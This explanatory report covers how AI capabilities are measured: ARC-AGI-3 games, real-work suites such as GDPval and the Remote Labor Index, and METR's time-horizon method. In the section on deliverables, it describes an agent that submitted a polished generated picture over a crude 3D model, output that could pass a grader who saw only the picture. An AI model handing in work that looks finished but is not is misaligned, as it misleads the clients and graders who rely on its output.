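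The tester can also have the system replay a finished game, since a player who has understood the rules no longer needs to explore. A system that needs 200 actions on its first attempt and 190 on its second probably finished both times without understanding the rules. The foundation makes a related comparison for people, between the best first attempts and an estimate of the fewest actions possible. A harder check is to change the task slightly. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a system that has solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related tasks. In the invented puzzle above, the solver might have to identify which of two finished grids obeys the rule, or build an input that produces a given output.

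Systems can learn during a test without any change to the underlying model. The agents that Frieder describes test guesses about a game with short series of moves, then write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs into files. They consult these files later, when the earlier moves no longer fit in the model's working context. The tester should decide beforehand whether to keep the files between games. Deleting them isolates what the system learns within a game, while keeping them lets the tester see whether it gets better at learning games in general. Testing under both conditions measures both kinds of learning but costs twice as much.

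### Video games that developers have never seen

Some proposals go further and would test AI systems on full video games unknown to the systems' developers. Published games are a weak test because the web is full of guides to them. GPT-5.6 beat Pokémon FireRed, a game from 2004, before scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI attributes much of that low score to the harness. Even so, beating FireRed could not have shown whether the model could play a game without such guides.

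ARC-AGI-3 is the closest existing test, though its games usually take minutes and leave out language, characters and long stories. A broader test could use ten unreleased games from different studios, with each game lasting several hours. One might involve running a harbour and another questioning witnesses who lie. First-time human players and the AI system would start on the same day, with the same controls and no guides. The games should pause between actions, as they do in ARC-AGI-3, unless the tester also wants to measure reaction speed.

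Ordinary games rely on conventions that experienced players know, such as hearts for health and keys for locked doors, and a language model's training data describes all of them. The tester could therefore produce a second version of each game in which some conventions mislead, so that hearts drain health and keys attract guards. Experienced human players would slow down too, so the tester would measure how much more the system slows down than they do, and how soon it recovers.

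Each game could be used for only one round of testing, because recordings and guides would appear soon after its release. Ten games are also too few for a precise average, so the tester should report the result for each game and avoid ranking systems on small differences. A system that finished nearly all the games as quickly as first-time players would have shown that it can learn unfamiliar rules over several hours, including rules that contradict what it had read, but not that it can do practical work such as accounting.

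## Building a test from real work

The most direct way to test whether a system can do accounting is to give it accounting work. A real-work suite is a benchmark whose tasks come from paid human work or closely imitate it. Companies and research groups have built several since 2025, and the best scores on the four compared here range from about 16% to about 80%. The suites differ in which work they cover, how they select tasks from it, how much information they supply, what they require the system to produce, and how much weight they give each task.

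### Choosing the population of work

The population is all the work that the score should describe. Test builders who want to cover American jobs usually start with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides each occupation into tasks. It lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including drafting contracts and supervising legal assistants.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, it includes about five occupations, those with the largest total wages among the mostly digital ones. GPT-4o labelled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with extra weight for important and frequent tasks. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

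The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI based their *Remote Labor Index* on freelance work, using the job categories of Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They rejected O*NET because even its detailed list of work activities has entries as general as "Retrieve information from electronic sources". Nearly every office job includes that activity, so a test suite can cover many activities and still test little of the work. GDPval's public tasks cover 26 of O*NET's 41 general activities (63%) but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks (14%).

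Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed *Agents' Last Exam* to cover a broad range of work. They grouped occupations that do similar work with software, left out sectors whose core work isn't digital, and arrived at 55 fields in 13 industries, with 1,490 tasks. By their count, 16 earlier benchmarks together miss 13 of the 55 fields. The comparison favours their own suite, since they chose the fields and then collected tasks for each one.

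SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, thinks GDP and O*NET are both the wrong starting point. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) expect AI's effect to be concentrated in a few fields and point out that many tasks elsewhere don't justify the price of a leading model. Their suite, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 domains. Most are technical, such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI research itself, but finance and law are included too. The suite deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing expensive models, but it depends on the forecast that AI's effect will be concentrated. Because GDPx omits most fields, it also can't support a claim about "most economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's Charter.

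The population of work that a test samples from also needs a date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew. Most of the Remote Labor Index projects with known dates come from the five years before its release, so they represent what clients were buying before much of that shift.

### Drawing the tasks

In a random sample, every task in the population has a known chance of selection, so the tester can calculate how far the sample's score is likely to be from the score on all the work. None of the four suites uses a random sample. Their builders asked professionals or data companies to supply tasks and then filtered the submissions.

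GDPval's contributors, who had an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 30 tasks per occupation from their own work. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers for an average of $41 each, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after cleaning. The freelancers chose what to sell and may have preferred projects they were proud of or could easily hand over. Contributors to Agents' Last Exam uploaded past projects that had taken them days or weeks. When the paper appeared, 323 of the test's 1,490 tasks were still awaiting quality control.

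Selecting tasks by how well AI already does them affects the score most directly. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already complete many of those projects, so they would provide little information. That makes sense for comparing models, but the score then understates how much freelance work AI can do. If writing made up 20% of freelance projects, and a system could complete 90% of those and 15.8% of the rest, its overall rate would be about 31%.

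Editing can also make tasks harder. The makers of another suite, APEX-Agents, used language models to increase the difficulty of its tasks, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison from the research group Epoch AI. Brand and Burnham were unsure how far this had moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

Choosing tasks for convenience introduces a different bias. Some earlier builders took tasks from their own computer histories, which over-represented computer scientists' work. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) avoided this by starting with the O*NET job categories that employ the most people. A tester could go further and sample in two stages. The tester first draws occupations at random, with probability proportional to the hours people work in them. Several employers in each occupation then list every assignment they finished in a given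 month, and the tester draws from the lists. Some assignments will be unusable, perhaps because they contain private data. The tester should report how many and why, so that readers know what share of the work the score leaves out.

### How much context to supply

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the system the information it needs and little else. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a prospective client, using the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. At a real company, the manager might first have to find out which of four price lists is current.

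Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this help matters. They rewrote the prompts to leave out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new prompts were on average 42% as long as the originals. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training and evaluation data for AI developers. The test sets 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law in 33 simulated workplaces. The files include duplicates and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. For example, a system might have to decide whether leaked data counts as personal under European law, using folders that also hold another client's documents and other countries' privacy laws. Brand and Burnham could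 not tell how closely this clutter resembles that of a real office.

In all three of these suites, the system gets one message, works alone and hands in the result, whereas a good employee would ask about an ambiguous request. To allow for questions, a tester can write down the facts a client would know and have a person answer the system from that list. Running each task with both a full and a short prompt also helps, because the gap between the scores shows how much the system depends on somebody else having organised the work. The files and the grading standard stay the same, so most of the extra work is running and grading the task again.

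### Which deliverable to demand

A test covers more of a job when it requires a more finished product. About 90% of APEX-Agents tasks end in a text response. GDPval mostly requires documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index requires products such as floor plans, animations, 3D models and playable games.

A tester should ask for the working files as well as the finished product. In one freelance project, the client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic images made from that model. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model. A grader who saw only the picture might have accepted the submission.

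Automatic grading further restricts what a task can ask for. Sun and colleagues want outputs that a script can check wherever possible. They would reject a task to design a role-playing game with monsters, because nothing in it can be checked objectively, but would accept one to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. Reproducing a game takes skill, but it leaves out deciding what would be fun to play, which is a large part of a designer's job.

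### How much each task should count

A hypothetical economy has three occupations: 800 clerks who work 30 hours a week at $20 an hour, 150 lawyers who work 45 hours at $80, and 50 chip designers who work 45 hours at $100. A system passes 90% of the clerks' tasks, 40% of the lawyers' and 20% of the designers'. The table shows its overall score under five sets of weights. The last set is based on one tester's guess about where AI will matter most.

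| Weighted by | Clerks | Lawyers | Chip designers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, all equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Number of workers | 80% | 15% | 5% | 79% |
| Hours worked | 73% | 20% | 7% | 75% |
| Wages paid | 39% | 43% | 18% | 56% |
| Expected effect of AI | 10% | 30% | 60% | 33% |

All five scores describe the same system. Weighting by workers is useful for estimating how many people's jobs resemble what the system can do, and weighting by hours for estimating the share of working time. Weighting by wages comes closest to measuring economic value, although it undervalues useful work that is badly paid. Weighting by expected effect helps a buyer who already knows which fields matter to them.

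A test builder has to choose how much each occupation counts as well as which occupations to include. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by their total wages but gave each one the same number of tasks, so they count equally in the average regardless of their total wages. One part of Agents' Last Exam has 55 tasks, one for each field. Average scores for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. Education has a larger workforce than computational mathematics, which would justify giving it more weight, and doing so would lower the overall score.

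The Remote Labor Index reports both a plain count of completed projects and a count weighted by price. At launch the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers charged, or 1.2%. Weighting by price also changed the ranking. Grok 4 completed slightly more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 compared with $1,180. If testers publish the result for each occupation or project, readers can apply their own weights.

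### First and later results

| Suite | What counts as success | Best result at launch | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | experts judge the work as good as or better than a professional's | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 79.9%, 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | a reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5%, Manus, October 2025 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
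| Agents' Last Exam | full credit from the task's checks | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 in Codex, 2026 | – |
| GDPx | varies by domain; all-or-nothing in law and finance | 12%, Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

GDPval is the closest of the four to saturation. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February 2026, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). The 79.9% comes from Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard*. Epoch AI notes that the public results include one figure for wins alone and another for wins plus ties, so the rise from 74% is exact only if the 79.9% also includes ties.

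Mazeika and colleagues grouped the faults that human evaluators had described in about 400 early evaluations on the Remote Labor Index. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. A deliverable could have several faults. One agent produced an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Scale AI describes a jewellery project in which the client wanted a different cut of diamond in an existing ring. The agent ignored the supplied image and submitted pictures of two new rings that did not match each other. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for data displays.

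The rise to 15.8% reflects better models and a much more generous set-up. Several of the 2025 agents had a default limit of one hour, and deliverables cost an average of $2.34 each. In 2026 each project could take up to 24 hours, with a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The systems could use more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. With this set-up, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5 has since had successors, so the best rate today is probably higher.

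Some reports, including one by The Decoder, give Fable 5's score as 16.1% rather than 15.8%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The two scores fit 35 successes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, which suggests that the evaluators later finished the set. The difference is much smaller than the margin of error, since the 95% interval for 15.8% on 240 projects runs from about 12% to 21%.

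Scores on Agents' Last Exam drop steeply as the tasks get harder. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 24.0% overall, but it passed 38.1% of the easiest group of public tasks and none of the hardest. No configuration passed more than 2.6% of the hardest group. Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 22.0% overall, but its runs cost about $2,400, compared with about $570 for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

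Fable 5.2 came second on GDPx with 16.4%. It trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by the equivalent of about six of the 206 tasks, a gap small enough that chance could explain it. Safety filters lower both models' scores by blocking some requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those domains and gives partial credit in law and finance. The main ranking is more useful to a buyer, who gets nothing from a refusal, while the second comes closer to measuring ability.

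### Why the percentages differ so much

Differences between models explain little of this, because a single model also gets very different scores on different tests. GPT-5 beat the human professional on 39.0% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects.

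The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling, where a system has to look at or listen to its own output to notice mistakes. Its projects also take humans longer, an average of 29 hours compared with about 7 for GDPval. But length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Index did not fall as projects got longer.

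The pass standard can shift a score by tens of points. On the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex had a pass rate of 38.1% but an average score of 64.7%, because many outputs met some but not all of the requirements. A company that reported the average instead of the pass rate would make the same outputs look far better.

Strict grading does not seem to explain why the freelance scores are so low. GDPval graders can prefer the professional's work even when the model's is usable. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Counting all acceptable work as a success would raise GDPval scores and widen the gap with the freelance suite.

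Builders also decide how much room a test leaves for higher scores. Kan and colleagues present GDPx's difficulty as its most notable feature, because a test on which the best model scores 12% can distinguish between future models for longer. For the same reason, Sun and colleagues set aside a group of tasks that almost no system can pass. A low launch score is therefore partly a result of design, since adding 200 easy tasks from the same fields would raise it without any improvement in the models.

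### How much of the economy the benchmarks cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks with all of O*NET. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to every O*NET task that the prompt seemed to represent. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it, and an occupation as covered if it had at least one such task. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (4.9%). Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

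Coverage is very uneven. It extends to 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners, and six of the 22 job families have none. Benchmarks cover many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do, although AI could plausibly help with all three jobs. Benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks in occupations with large total wages.

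Mercor sells evaluation data, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps, and its own APEX is among the 29 benchmarks. It acknowledges that any incomplete list makes coverage look too low. It left out saturated benchmarks and limited the number from each job family. Its requirement of at least 25 public tasks would also exclude the Remote Labor Index, which has published only ten. However, the standard for counting a task as covered is low. O*NET treats preparing legal documents, including wills, patent applications and mortgages, as a single task, and five prompts about leases would be enough to cover it.

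Low coverage leaves almost any overall result possible. Suppose a model passes 80% of the covered tasks, and every O*NET task has equal weight:

- It passes about 739 of the 924 covered tasks.
- If it fails all 17,873 others, its overall pass rate is 739 / 18,797, or 3.9%.
- If it passes all the others, the rate is (739 + 17,873) / 18,797, or 99.0%.

The range is 95 points wide because the benchmarks leave 95% of the tasks uncovered. A better score on the covered tasks would shift the range by a few points at most, without narrowing it. Weighting tasks by hours narrows the range only slightly. If the benchmarks cover 10% of working time, the same 80% score is compatible with an overall score from 8% to 98%.

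### The work that suites leave out, and the cost of including it

A tester who narrows the range by assuming that the uncovered tasks resemble the covered ones is making a doubtful assumption, because builders leave out particular kinds of work. GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, private information, proprietary software or communication between people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require a team, a conversation with the client or a long wait for the outcome. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), who tested models on their own organisation's work in *We tried to automate Epoch*, also observe that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade.

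del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, measured how restrictive the cheapest kind of test is. They took 2,058 core O*NET tasks from finance, management and computing occupations and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet assess which ones suited a practical exam using only text and no tools, with automatic grading. Only 149 qualified, or 7%. These are office jobs, where a text-only test should reach further than it does in nursing or construction.

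Most of the excluded work is possible to test, but each kind brings its own expense:

- Physical work requires a robot, premises and supervision. The household test proposed earlier needs 120 visits to compare a robot with people on 60 chores.
- Work with clients or colleagues requires people to play those parts in every run, for the human baseline as well as for the system.
- Private material requires permission and careful replacement of names and figures. Mazeika and colleagues dropped most legal categories because of personal information.
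- Some results take a long time to appear. A website's new search ranking may take months to show, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.
- Work that a script can't check requires expert graders.

Expert grading is expensive. For GDPval's main results, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on the 220 public tasks and had three experts grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. They estimated that a first review costs $86 on average, based on 109 minutes at median wages. At that rate, grading one model costs about $170,000, roughly 70 times what it cost to run Fable 5 on the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam. Buying finished work makes tasks cheaper to collect. At $41 each, 550 old freelance projects cost about $23,000, while commissioning the final 240 from scratch would have cost about $144,000.

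A tester who can't afford to cover every task can test a small random sample of the ones left out. Suppose the tester draws 100 of the 17,873 uncovered tasks at random, pays to test them properly, and the model passes 30. Its estimated pass rate over all O*NET tasks is then about 32%, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 42%. Without the sample, the rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. At an average of $2,000 per task, the sample would cost $200,000, not much more than grading one model on GDPval. It could cost considerably less, because many of the 100 tasks would require a physical body, and a system without one can be marked as failing those without a test.

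## Setting difficulty by how long people take

A pass rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how difficult the tasks were. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Even people who have never seen the tasks can understand a difficulty given in hours, and METR's chart of time horizons has become well known. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start a campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters include the US senator Bernie Sanders.

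### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. METR's range from seconds to about 30 hours and are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Time skilled people on each task, with the same instructions and tools as the model. About four people usually try each one. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean.
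3. Run the model six times on every task and record each success or failure.
4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at each human time. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20.
5. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the time at which it crosses 80%. These are the 50% and 80% horizons.

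A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. A long task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could be split among 1,000 people. Debugging a complex system is a better example, since each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

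The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model often succeeds or fails consistently on a given task. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a model on a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Trying again therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests, but a user who learns which tasks a model handles reliably can do much better than 50%.

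### A worked example

The curve has the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(H / t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon and s is the slope. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, so that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6.

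| Human time for the task | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

For the 80% horizon, the log-odds must be ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 16 hours halved 2.31 times is about 3.2 hours. For the 99% horizon, the log-odds must be 4.595, which gives 7.66 doublings and a horizon of just under 5 minutes.

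The 99% figure is an extrapolation that depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. With the same 50% horizon, a slope of 0.5 would put it at 1.6 minutes and a slope of 0.7 at 10 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also tries a different curve, in which the chance of success falls exponentially with human time. Such a curve with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. On the paper's mathematics problems, the two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, so data of this kind may not show which curve is right.

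To check the figure directly, a tester would need hundreds of tasks that take people about five minutes. With only 100 such tasks, the difference between 99% and 97% is two failures, and a perfect system would score only 98% if two of the tasks were faulty. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon.

The 80% horizon has a milder form of the same problem. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that two numbers determine the whole curve, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Suppose the model in the example improves only on long tasks, and the new fit has a 50% horizon of 24 hours and a slope of 0.4. Its 80% horizon drops from 3.2 hours to 2.2, even though it has not become worse at any task. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are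 wrong by an order of magnitude.

### Horizons from March 2025 to November 2026

METR introduced the method in a March 2025 paper that used 170 tasks. METR found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached roughly an hour. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number estimated to take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

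The new suite changed the horizons of models that METR had already tested. The table gives 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
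| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the estimates for older models moved down and those for newer models moved up. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The measured pace of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks the tester adds. A tester who plans to report a trend should write down the rules for selecting tasks before expanding the suite.

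Models soon became too capable for the new suite to measure precisely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that less than two months later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model failed too few tasks to show the limit of its ability. A rise from roughly one hour in March 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026 implies a doubling about every three months, but the ends of that interval imply doubling times from about two months to four and a half. The estimates also became more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16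 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some AI capabilities are still improving exponentially.

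The update also covers work that requires judgement, where models did less well. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, and a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". This improvement is consistent with staff finding none of the evaluations useful if the bar is lower than what they would actually use.

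The curve needs tasks with a clear success or failure, and experts may disagree about whether a philosophical argument succeeds. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain hard to establish. Even a very long time horizon on checkable tasks therefore can't support a claim about a researcher's whole job. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that success on tasks delegated inside OpenAI and Google also falls far short of what METR's trend would suggest.

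### Whether human time tracks difficulty for a model

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. For tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time barely tracked difficulty for the models. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the straight line METR assumes. One possible reason is that people need longer to write 60 lines of code than six, while the two may be equally easy for a model that writes either in one go.

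An improvement in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted success on unseen tasks better, on all 12 measures, than a variant METR had also tried, a straight line with the same slope for every model. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding changes how to read the early part of the trend more than it changes recent figures. But it makes the 99% horizon in the worked example even less trustworthy, since 5 minutes falls inside the flat stretch.

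Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on an abstract scale, using an item-response model, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability together. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's numbers are therefore a good guide to which models are more capable, even where expressing ability in minutes is misleading. But nobody knows whether the straight-line relationship continues beyond a day, so testers need to check it again whenever they add longer tasks.

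The human times are uncertain as well. METR treats each one as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts, and for 29% of tasks it comes from an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation:

- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- The confidence intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider.
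- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

If a reported horizon of 16 hours is off by up to a factor of 2.3, the true horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The error matters less for forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at about four months per doubling, it would shift the forecast date by a little under five months.

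Moss fitted four statistical models to METR's data and found that they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A stable doubling time is therefore good evidence of how fast horizons have grown, but much weaker evidence of future growth.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), a study from MIT, tested the link between time and success on a much broader range of work. The researchers started with the tasks in O*NET and used GPT-4 to select the ones where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote two examples of each task, and more than 40 models produced answers. People with experience of the job estimated how long each example would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits. The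 preliminary results include more than 17,000 ratings.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of an acceptable answer by 0.31, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 52%. That is a drop of 0.09 per doubling of human time, compared with 0.6 in the worked example.

Mertens and colleagues call progress along a steep curve a crashing wave, because models quickly go from failing most tasks near the horizon to completing most of them. They call progress along a flat curve a rising tide, because success improves gradually on tasks of every length. The difference is large even if horizons double equally fast. They found a doubling time of 3.8 months. At that pace, a slope of 0.6 would raise a model's success on a task from 50% to 87% in a year, but their flat slope would raise it only to about 57%. They themselves estimate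 a yearly gain of 8 to 11 percentage points.

A flat curve also makes the horizon very sensitive to the pass mark. In their fitted curves, which pool all the models, the 50% horizon is about 55 hours if a minimally sufficient answer counts as a success, but about 2 hours if the answer has to be of average quality (a rating of 8). If it has to be of superior quality, there is no useful horizon, because success is below 50% even on one-minute tasks.

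In about three quarters of job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so task length was a poor predictor of success. The measured slopes may be too flat because the human times are workers' estimates. If workers label some two-hour tasks "8 hours" and some eight-hour tasks "2 hours", the two groups will have similar success rates even when length matters. People rating long reports may also miss errors that an automatic check would catch, which would inflate success rates on long tasks. Combining different models and occupations is a less likely explanation, because the slope hardly changed when Mertens and colleagues controlled for both.

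METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A critic writing in Transformer objects that these trends are weak evidence, because many of the horizons in other fields rest on annotators' guesses and AI companies train heavily for all the benchmarks involved. METR also found that human time was only weakly related to success on video-understanding tasks. Someone applying the method to a new kind of work should plot success against human time before calculating a horizon. If the curve is nearly flat, success rates at several task lengths are more informative than a single horizon.

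### Collecting a human baseline

The tester should recruit people who do this kind of work for a living, since "skilled-human time" otherwise has no clear meaning. METR's contractors are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias that outsiders can't check for without more data. If a tester gives the longest tasks to the best people, those tasks will seem shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the measured growth in horizons will be too slow. Assigning qualified people to tasks at random avoids this bias.

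The tester also has to decide whether the people being timed may use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR allowed language models in the human attempts on one group of machine learning tasks, while its own baseline assumes a median AI researcher working without them. People finish sooner with AI help, so the tasks count as shorter and the model's time horizon falls. Unaided baselines are easier to compare across years because AI tools keep improving, but fewer and fewer professionals work without them.

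How people are paid also affects how long they take. An hourly wage alone rewards slow work, and a flat fee for each attempt tempts people to give up on hard tasks. A sensible compromise is an hourly wage with a bonus for a correct result and another for speed. The tester should allow perhaps three times the expected length, and pay for the hours worked even when the attempt fails.

Failed attempts contain information that METR's average leaves out. Suppose four people try a task with a limit of 16 hours. Two finish, in 6 and 10 hours, and the other two are still working when time runs out. The geometric mean of the successful times is 7.7 hours. Counting each failure as 16 hours raises the mean to 11.1, which is still too low because those two people would have needed longer. Statisticians call such incomplete times censored and have standard methods for estimating the average from them.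 Someone who quits after an hour out of boredom is a different case, so the tester should record why each attempt ended.

The report should also give the share of people who succeeded. Without it, readers may compare a model's 50% success rate with an imaginary professional who never fails. In this example half of the people succeeded, so a model with that rate would have matched them.

Even a skilled contractor is new to the project. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers and says its times probably overstate how long the work takes someone who already knows the code. Suppose a contractor needs ten hours to fix an error in a shop's payment software, including six to learn how the program works. An employee who wrote part of it might need three. If that ratio held for every task, a horizon of 16 hours based on contractors' times would be less than 5 hours based on employees'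 times. A tester who wants to compare a model with a company's staff should therefore also time some employees on tasks from their own projects and report both horizons.

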